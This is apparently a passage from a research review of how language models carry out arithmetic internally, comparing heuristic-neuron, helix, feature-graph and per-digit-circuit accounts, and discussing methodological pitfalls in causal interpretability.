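To test whether the labels matter causally, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons with a given label. They then compared accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic with accuracy on prompts that did not, using only prompts the model had answered correctly. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit. On those prompts, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

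According to the researchers, accuracy did not fall further because some neurons do not respond to every prompt that fits their label, and because other heuristics still support the right answer. They therefore ran a second experiment that removed several heuristics at once. For each prompt, they identified the heuristics that should apply and disabled the neurons that best matched them. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply.

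The second experiment shows that the labels can predict which neurons an answer depends on. It is weaker evidence against a general algorithm, because an algorithm spread over many neurons would also fail if it lost the neurons most active for a given sum. A stricter test would replace each neuron's activation with the value its label predicts, as Nanda and colleagues did with their formulas for modular addition. Nikankin and colleagues did not do this. When they showed that 200 neurons per layer were enough, they left those neurons' real activations in place, including anything the labels miss.

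Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems the model got wrong, although they had expected that fewer might. The heuristic neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit in those cases, which they consider the main reason for the errors. But the model's choice also depends on how much the heuristics add to other answers. In the table above, if another heuristic added two points to 262, the model would choose it over 264, even though 264's total stayed at four.

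### Development during training

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a bag of heuristics replaces an earlier method during training, as the angle-adding method replaced memorisation in modular addition. They examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

The study found that the heuristics developed gradually during training rather than replacing an earlier mechanism. The share of the final heuristic neurons that already had their final label rose steadily. At each stage, these neurons accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution to performance. Disabling 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that applied to a prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

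In a summary of the work, Nikankin and colleagues say this result makes a separate algorithmic mechanism unlikely. The result is evidence against a second mechanism that could produce the answers without these neurons, but it does not rule out an algorithm that uses the same neurons. The study also leaves out the period before step 23,000, when the model was first learning arithmetic.

### Symbols, word problems and code

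A model with a general mechanism for addition should use it whether a problem appears as "47 + 85 =", a short story or a line of Python. Naganna and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The format of a problem strongly affects accuracy in all three. On the same multiplications, Llama-3-8B gets 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems, while Llama-3.2-1B gets 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%.

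The researchers identified the most important late-layer neurons separately for each format, again from problems the model had solved. The three sets overlapped most when the researchers kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the overlap declined as they added less important ones. The models thus seem to use a core of neurons common to all three formats, along with others that are more specific to one format.

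The shared neurons also passed both causal tests. Disabling them sharply reduced performance in every format, while disabling random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the late layers preserved nearly all performance once the sets were large enough. Both tests left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so the results apply only to the last part of the computation.

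Naganna and colleagues found calculations that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

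Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in one shared circuit rather than from separate circuits for each format. But the copied activations may already contain the answer. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers copied neuron activations from layer 16 onwards, and a probe can identify the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards in all three formats. Nearly four-fifths of the labels on the shared neurons for symbolic addition describe the result, such as its range or its last digit. A neuron that activates for sums from 260 to 270 and one that activates for sums ending in 4 can together pass on 264, regardless of how the model calculated it.

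We would also expect a repair to succeed if the model worked out code and symbols separately and sent both results through the same output stage. A successful repair is therefore good evidence for a shared variable in the late layers, but it cannot show whether the formats share a computation earlier. A useful control copies activations from a different calculation. If the model then gives the answer to that calculation, the neurons are carrying a result. Naganna and colleagues included such a condition, but they base their conclusion on the contrast between matching activations and random neurons.

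They also checked whether the shared neurons have the same function in each format. In Llama-3-8B, an average of only 30.6% of these neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats.

| Operation | Exactly the same labels in all three formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

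In the smallest model, the figures ranged from 6.0% for division to 36.0% for addition. Requiring an exact match is strict, because it excludes a neuron that has two labels in one format and only one of them in another. On a more lenient measure, the overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats averaged 0.75 in Llama-3-8B (1 means identical sets). But the comparison is also too generous in one way, because the labels name only broad families. A neuron that responded to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 400 to 430 in code would be labeled "result range" in both formats.

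Different formats do not always share so many neurons. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared digits with number words in 13 models, using prompts such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words, 17.9% with Spanish words and 6.8% with Italian words. The researchers selected the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most in each format. The sets for digits and English words had an average overlap of 0.145 on the same scale from 0 to 1, meaning they shared about a quarter of their neurons. The overlap with digits was about half as large for Spanish and Italian.

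The two studies selected neurons in different ways. Naganna and colleagues used only correct answers, and their models always had to produce a number token. De Varda and colleagues used the models' own answers, right or wrong, so some of the low overlap may reflect failed attempts. They also chose neurons by swapping plus and minus signs, which favours neurons that respond to the operation.

Their results suggest that sharing neurons helps. Models that used more of the same neurons for digits and English words did better on sums in English words, with a correlation of 0.75. When a model made little use of its digit neurons on a verbal problem, it nearly always got the problem wrong, but using them more did not guarantee a correct answer. The researchers say they can measure whether two formats use the same neurons but cannot infer what those neurons compute.

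### Circuits that change with the length of the numbers

A general method for addition should also work the same way for numbers of different lengths. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested this in Gemma-2-2b in a workshop study, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*. They used numbers of one to eight digits in all 64 combinations of lengths, such as a four-digit number plus a two-digit one. Each prompt included two solved sums of the same kind.

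The model did worse on longer numbers and better when the longer number came first. Sun and colleagues patched one attention head at a time to find which heads mattered for each combination of lengths. The results fell into three clusters: sums of equal-length numbers, sums with a one-digit number, and the rest. Within the one-digit cluster, the important heads also depended on whether the longer number came first. The researchers conclude that the model changes its algorithm with the form of the sum.

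The evidence shows a change in components more clearly than a change in algorithm. Gemma-2 tokenizes numbers one digit at a time, so the positions of the digits that a column-by-column method needs depend on the lengths of the numbers. The model might use different attention heads to fetch those digits and still add them in the same way. The study also left out MLPs, which Nikankin and colleagues found to matter most for arithmetic in the models they studied.

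A follow-up by Sun (2025), *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, included the MLPs. Sun ranked all the connections between components by importance, rather than choosing a fixed set of components, and compared the rankings. The 64 combinations formed about five groups under a fairly strict similarity criterion and a single group under a looser one, so some important components seem to be common to all of them.

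The groups of sums matched differences in performance. Swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and sums with the longer number first belonged to a different group from sums with the longer number second. Sun argues that the model has not fully learned that a + b equals b + a, but acknowledges that different circuits can carry out the same procedure. The change in accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the difference in circuits alone, since a reliable adder would give the same answer in either order.

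### Comparing quantities with units

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) defined heuristics from the task, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found theirs by examining neurons. They asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if a rule based on it alone gives the wrong answer in at least one case. Two examples are "choose the larger number" and "choose the larger unit."

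The correct rule compares the numbers and the units together. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, then

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

and the first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger. Qwen3-4B-Base chose correctly every time when the margin was between 1 and 2 in either direction, but only 75 to 79% of the time when it was within 0.2 of zero.

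Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. The table shows how much of the variation each set of predictors explained (R²) for metric lengths.

| Predictors | All comparisons | Close comparisons (margin within 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Number difference and unit difference, exact values | 0.712 | 0.063 |
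| Number difference and unit difference, signs only | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The signs, which record only which number is larger and which unit is larger, were the best predictors of the model's preferences. When the units differ and the comparison is close, the two signs always conflict, so a model that relied only on them could not determine the right answer.

The researchers also looked for subspaces that encode the number difference and the unit difference. They replaced the contents of each subspace with those from another comparison and predicted what the model should answer. In the most closely matched test, the predictions were right 89% of the time, compared with 81% for subspaces that encoded the two quantities in a common unit and about 50% by chance.

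These interventions are good evidence that the model compares numbers and units separately instead of first converting to a common unit. They are weaker evidence for heuristics, because a model could compare quantities perfectly without converting them by adding the exact number difference to the exact unit difference. The main evidence for heuristics is therefore the predictive success of the signs and the errors in close comparisons. Sasaki and colleagues allow that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in the same model.

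### The working test at two grains

The working test gives different results for a single heuristic and for addition as a whole. A single heuristic's pattern might be all subtractions with results from 150 to 180, and the candidate common factor is the group of neurons with that label. Disabling such groups reduced accuracy by an average of 29 points on the prompts that fit their patterns. The effect was moderate and somewhat specific, since accuracy usually fell less on other prompts.

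To show coverage, an experiment would have to predict something more precise than failure. An experimenter could make the neurons that promote answers from 150 to 180 promote answers from 180 to 210 instead, then measure whether the logits shift accordingly on every prompt whose answer falls in the original range. Until someone does this, the evidence supports treating each heuristic as a partial common factor for its own pattern.

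Each heuristic covers much less of subtraction as a whole. Of the 45,451 subtractions with numbers up to 300 and no negative results, 4,216, or about 9%, have results from 150 to 180. A heuristic for even results applies to about half of all cases, but it does not distinguish between even answers.

Taken together, the 3,200 neurons cover the whole operation, but so would the million entries of a look-up table. To qualify as a common factor for addition, the neurons would need to share a method, so that one change to it altered all the sums predictably. No experiment described here found such a change. Llama3-8B does appear to have shared variables before and after these neurons. The same attention heads bring in the two numbers for every sum, and late-layer activations carry the answer in every format. The evidence for a bag of heuristics concerns the steps in between.

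The neuron-level studies establish that the neurons have recognisable local patterns and that the model needs many of them at once. As in modular addition, though, neurons that look like separate heuristics could still share a method. Those that respond to last digits or to remainders might be parts of a repeating code for numbers. The next section considers evidence for helical codes and for an account of addition with two parallel paths.

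### Answers in one step

The arithmetic studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest models now available, and mostly examined answers produced in a single step. The results may also depend on how numbers are split into tokens. Llama3 receives 226 as one token, but column-by-column subtraction needs separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that process one digit at a time might work differently.

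A model that adds numbers by writing out each digit and carry can read them again before the next step, so it needs to handle only a few digits at a time. It could use heuristics or a table of the 100 single-digit sums for each column and still follow a general procedure for the whole sum.

Sasaki and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model trained to reason in writing. When it compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted the first length, but wrote that the second was a tiny fraction of a millimetre. The written conversions follow the general rule, but they do not show how the model produces each number internally.

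Sun found preliminary evidence that prompting Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b to reason step by step made the important internal connections more consistent across different groups of questions. However, the questions were about whether statements about sports were plausible, so the result may not apply to arithmetic.

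## Number representations and feature graphs for the same additions

The arithmetic neurons of a language model look like separate heuristics when examined one at a time. Other researchers report more order when they study the same kind of sum through directions across many neurons, or through features that a second network learns from the model. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the literature into two main camps, one that finds an algorithm in language models and one that finds a bag of heuristics.

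### Numbers on a helix

In 2024, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reported that language models represent numbers partly as waves. Waves with short periods encode properties such as whether a number is even, and waves with long periods encode its approximate size. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described this representation precisely and tested whether models use it. They studied GPT-J (80.5% correct), Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama3.1-8B (98.0%) on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

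If a point goes round a circle as a number grows, as in modular addition, and also moves steadily along a line, it traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark's version has one line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. It predicts the model's activation for a number a as

activation(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100].

The brackets hold nine values. The matrix C, which the researchers fit separately for each layer, converts them into a full activation vector, which has 4,096 entries in GPT-J. To add two numbers, a model could add their angles on every circle, as the modular-addition network did. For 36 + 59, this gives:

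| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same angle on each of the four circles. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so the shorter periods help separate them, as extra frequencies do in modular addition.

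The line would be a poor basis for addition without the circles. GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99 lie very close to a straight line (R² of 0.997), but when Kantamneni and Tegmark added positions along it and chose the nearest number, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right. GPT-J got more than 80% right.

To test the helix causally, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's prediction for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer to a + b. For comparison, they patched in the real activation, its nine principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix. The table gives the largest average rise in any layer.

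| Task | Real activation | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation. It did better than the principal components, even though they come from the real activation and the helix's values come from a formula. It did worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

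Two controls make overfitting unlikely. When the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no causal effect.

### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with a version of the Clock algorithm. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. At some layers, a nine-value helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the final position's activation better than 27 principal components did.

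The researchers also replaced neurons' real values with values from a formula, which the study of heuristic neurons had not done. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons (4,587) were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. For each of these neurons, the researchers fitted its input as a sum of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, using the helix's four periods. When they patched in the fitted values and ablated all the other neurons, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real values. The corresponding replacement in the modular-addition network did not reduce accuracy, so the formulas describe GPT-J less completely than they describe that network.

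Kantamneni and Tegmark do not explain how MLPs 14 to 18 turn two helices into one. They suspect that these layers use the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, but could not isolate that step. The helix for a + b also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified method because its MLPs are *gated*, meaning each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. This matters for the comparison with the heuristic neurons because Nikankin and colleagues took most of their examples from Llama3-8B, whereas the detailed case for the Clock comes from GPT-J.

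### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, without assuming that it encodes numbers as waves. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, an *attribution graph* shows which active features influence one another and the answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers check its main results by changing the same features in the original model. They found the graphs informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

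For 36 + 59, the graph contains two paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding into a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the combination feature a look-up table feature because it acts like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums.

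The two paths together give 95, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. No step carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The size estimate already includes the effect of the carry, since it comes from the whole numbers rather than their tens digits.

A method like this should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten. If the estimate for 36 + 59 fell below 90, 85 would be closer to it than 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by ten, with 45.7% ten too low and 27.9% ten too high. A forgotten carry is an unlikely cause, because the answers that were ten too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to ten or more. GPT-J is a different model from Claude, and the researchers attribute its errors to the final conversion from helix to logits, but both accounts would explain why the last digit is usually right even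 when the answer is wrong.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process during training. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

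### The same feature in journals and tables

The feature for 6 + 9 also activates in text that contains no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it activates where an observation that began at minute 6 should end about 39 minutes later, at minute 45. It also activates in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

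In the citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit is the expected one, since 9 + 9 = 18. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9 but also supply the 9 that later features multiply by 3. The model can therefore use the same stored sum as an answer or as an intermediate step.

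### Separate circuits for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for a different arrangement, in which separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds digits. Llama 3 and Olmo 2 receive 347 as a single token, so nothing in the input marks its digits. The researchers selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished one single-digit sum from another at a given digit position. They then swapped the activations of one group between two additions. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so putting the units group's activations from the second addition into the first should change the first answer to 573.

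| Model | Units changed as predicted | Tens changed as predicted | Hundreds changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These figures include only answers in which the intended digit changed and the other two did not, and they come from the selection threshold that worked best for each group. In Llama 3 8B, the groups together included about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer. When the researchers swapped that model's units group, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability, and the intended answer gained 31. About 30 points went to answers that matched neither sum in at least one digit, so the swap also caused some general damage.

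Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristic neurons are fragments of these circuits. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The neurons would then share an organisation, but a units circuit could still contain a separate entry for every pair of digits.

Their main experiments avoided sums with carries. In a further test, they swapped in the units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. A column-by-column adder would change the answer from 578 to 582, but Llama 3 8B mostly favoured 572. The units group changes the last digit without producing a carry to the tens. The two-path account would predict this, because in that account the tens depend on a separate estimate of size.

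Carries may have a continuous form in models that write one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers, starting with the leftmost digit of the answer. Before it writes a digit, the model has to anticipate the carry from all the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues define a quantity whose whole part is that carry:

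carry potential = (sum of the next column)/10 + (sum of the column after that)/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. If the model estimates the potential with a little noise, it should make most of its mistakes when the true value is close to a whole number. At 1.98, a small error would turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. The model's errors followed this pattern, and most were off by one. The evidence comes mainly from probes and maps of the last layer, but it fits one imprecise procedure applied to every column better than a set of unrelated carry heuristics. Nothing about unrelated heuristics would predict errors at these values.

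### One adding mechanism for numbers, months and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed evidence about how a language model combines two numbers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six steps around a circle of twelve months, even though it represents months on such a circle.

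Much of the combining happens in the layer 18 MLP. Swapping the part of the activation that encodes the starting month changed the answer as predicted more than 95% of the time just before this MLP, but the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower just after it, where the researchers could swap the result instead. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result from the month question into the addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Even when the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the copied activation still produced the right sum (here 30) 63% of the time.

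Naganna and colleagues showed that different formats share neurons that carry the answer, but their repairs could not show whether the formats also share the calculation. Feucht and colleagues come closer to showing a shared calculation, because they found both the inputs and the result at the same MLP. In that layer, they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, that write to the part of the activation that holds the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that matter for months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

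The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's activity repeats at that group's period as the sum increases, and its neurons write to the circle with the same period. The researchers plotted the neurons' contributions for 18 + 4 in the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. In each of these groups, the contributions add up to an arrow that points towards the angle that represents 22.

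One neuron with period 5 shows how the multiplication might work. In questions about hours, one of its two readings responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The neuron multiplies the two readings, as the trigonometric identities require. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the two inputs between their readings in this way for months, weekdays and hours. For written sums, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate is only partly explained.

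### Heuristic neurons or samples of a periodic code

Suppose a neuron activates for sums that end in 4 and raises the logits of answers that end in 4. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a modulo heuristic, one of many independent contributions. It could also be one of several neurons that together encode an angle on the circle with period 10, each peaking at a different angle. Neurons in the modular-addition network would look much the same plotted individually, because they too respond most strongly to sums near one point on a circle.

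A reasonably good fit with waves does not rule out that such a neuron is purely a last-digit detector, because any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a mixture of waves. For example, a neuron that is fully on for sums ending in 4 and off for all others combines waves with periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. The first four each account for 2/9 of its variance and the last for 1/9, so the helix's periods of 10, 5 and 2 would explain 5/9, or about 56%.

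Periodicity in a network's number vectors is even weaker evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including a count of how often each number appears in the training text. An LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear probe could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors because the vectors for numbers with the same last digit were too spread out.

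Some experiments can separate the two readings:

| Experiment | Expected from separate last-digit heuristics | Expected from one periodic code | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the activation for numbers left out of the fit | No common formula to predict it | The formula works | It works for input numbers (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
| Replace neurons' values with wave formulas | Large losses where detectors are sharp | Little loss | GPT-J keeps about 75% of its performance (Kantamneni and Tegmark) |
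| Check which circles each neuron writes to | Several at once | One | One, for 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (Feucht and colleagues) |
| Set the angles to those of another sum | Little effect | The answer becomes that sum | It does, at ten times normal strength (Feucht and colleagues) |
| Activate a neuron for 4 and a neuron for 6 together | Answers ending in 4 and 6 tie | Answers ending in 5 win | None of these studies tried it |

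The last experiment would be the most direct. On the circle with period 10, the digit 4 is at 144° and 6 is at 216°. Adding two vectors of equal length at those angles gives a vector at 180°, the position of 5. Two separate heuristics would instead support 4 and 6 and have no effect on 5.

The evidence favours a periodic code for last digits and remainders, at least in GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B. The finding in the third row is especially hard to explain with last-digit detectors, because they would write to several circles. Neurons that respond to ranges are harder to explain with a periodic code. A wave with period 100 that peaks for results from 150 to 180 also peaks from 50 to 80, so a neuron that responds only to the higher range must use something besides that circle. The code may therefore explain some of the heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' list but not others.

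The periodic code may also matter less in some newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma4-12B for a subspace in which swapping activations swaps the answer, without assuming that the code was periodic. They found a 22-dimensional subspace, whose 11 most wave-like directions had 23% of the full effect, compared with 84% in a similar test on Llama3.1-8B.

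### What the helix and the last-digit features cover

For the helix, the pattern is addition of any two numbers from 0 to 99, and the candidate common factor is the set of directions that encode the angles and size of a + b. Results in GPT-J support treating these directions as a shared variable. The exact share of sums they account for is unknown, because Kantamneni and Tegmark report average changes in logits, not how often the answer changed as predicted. Juan and colleagues do report how often this happened for their subspace in Gemma4-12B. Swapping the subspace's contents produced the complete predicted answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or a picture.

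That subspace holds the results of more than one operation. The directions found for addition and subtraction kept an average of 77% of their effect when the researchers swapped them within text or within pictures. When the researchers swapped directions for the same operation between text and pictures, the figure was 53%, but it rose to 91% after a single rotation and rescaling. The model therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same way for text and pictures, but along partly different directions. These measurements come from layer 43 of 48, so they concern the result rather than the method that produced it.

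The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are the best candidate for a shared computation in any of these language models. They handle sums, months, weekdays and hours, and each group contributes to sums across the whole range. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only the two neurons with period 2, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is more like a column-by-column adder, in which every part contributes to every sum, than a set of heuristics for different regions. But the evidence covers only one layer of one model, and the 28 neurons worked less well when both numbers were large, probably because the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

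The last-digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have a much narrower pattern. Pairs with one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 make up 200 of the 10,000 possible pairs, or 2%. Within that pattern, the swap from 1995 to 1998 succeeds on both coverage and specificity, but it is one example, and Lindsey and colleagues do not report a success rate over many sums. Covering every pair of last digits takes 55 such combinations if order does not matter.

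A column-by-column adder may also look up single-digit sums, but it uses the same list in every column. In Claude's graph, the list gives only the last digit, and an estimate from the size path gives the rest. The method therefore covers all additions only if that estimate is accurate to within five for every pair. No experiment described here changed the estimate across many sums to see whether the answers changed accordingly.

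Most of these studies also use only numbers up to 100 or 1,000. In GPT-J, number representations jump sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as a sign that the model represents three-digit numbers in a separate space. A helix that works for every pair of numbers below 100 may therefore not extend to 100 + 5.

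## Disputes over how to read the evidence

A language model's arithmetic neurons can look like separate heuristics or parts of one periodic code, depending on how researchers examine them. In several studies, researchers have investigated how often different explanations fit the same network equally well, and whether a successful intervention can lead them to wrong conclusions about how the network works.

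### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit by running it with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

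They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The average circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of more than 45,000. One neuron can have two readings, depending on which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, so its activation is 0 when both are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It computes OR if any activation above 0.5 counts as true, and AND if only activations above 1.5 do.

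The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", for example. They tried two candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings in which every swap of activations had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

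These results could undermine both claims that networks use rules and claims that they use heuristics, since both depend on identifying what particular parts compute. But XOR has only four possible inputs, too few to distinguish a rule from a lookup table. An explanation of modular addition has to fit thousands of input pairs, and the formulas that Nanda and colleagues substituted for most of their network's neurons fit them. Running a circuit alone is also a weak test, because it shows that the circuit can produce the answers, not that the full network depends on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for excluding each part left out of the circuit. Some of the rival explanations also differ only in where in the network they place the same algorithm, which doesn't affect whether the network has a rule.

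### Patching a path the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units. The first unit holds x, the second always holds 0, and the third holds x. The output is

output = 2 × second unit + third unit.

The first unit varies but does not affect the output, the second could affect the output but never varies, and the third carries the signal.

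Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines the first and second units equally, copying from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden units start at (1, 0, 1). The patch raises the sum of the first two from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit, even though that unit still holds 1. The output changes because the patch turns a difference in the first unit, which has no influence on the output, into activity in the second unit, which is normally silent.

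Ablation would not expose the problem, because this direction would look both necessary and sufficient. Removing it from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0. Keeping only this direction leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0), which still gives the correct output of 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that the model has to complete with one of two names, such as Mary or John. They used an automatic search to find the direction in one MLP layer that best controlled the choice, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task.

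| What the researchers patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

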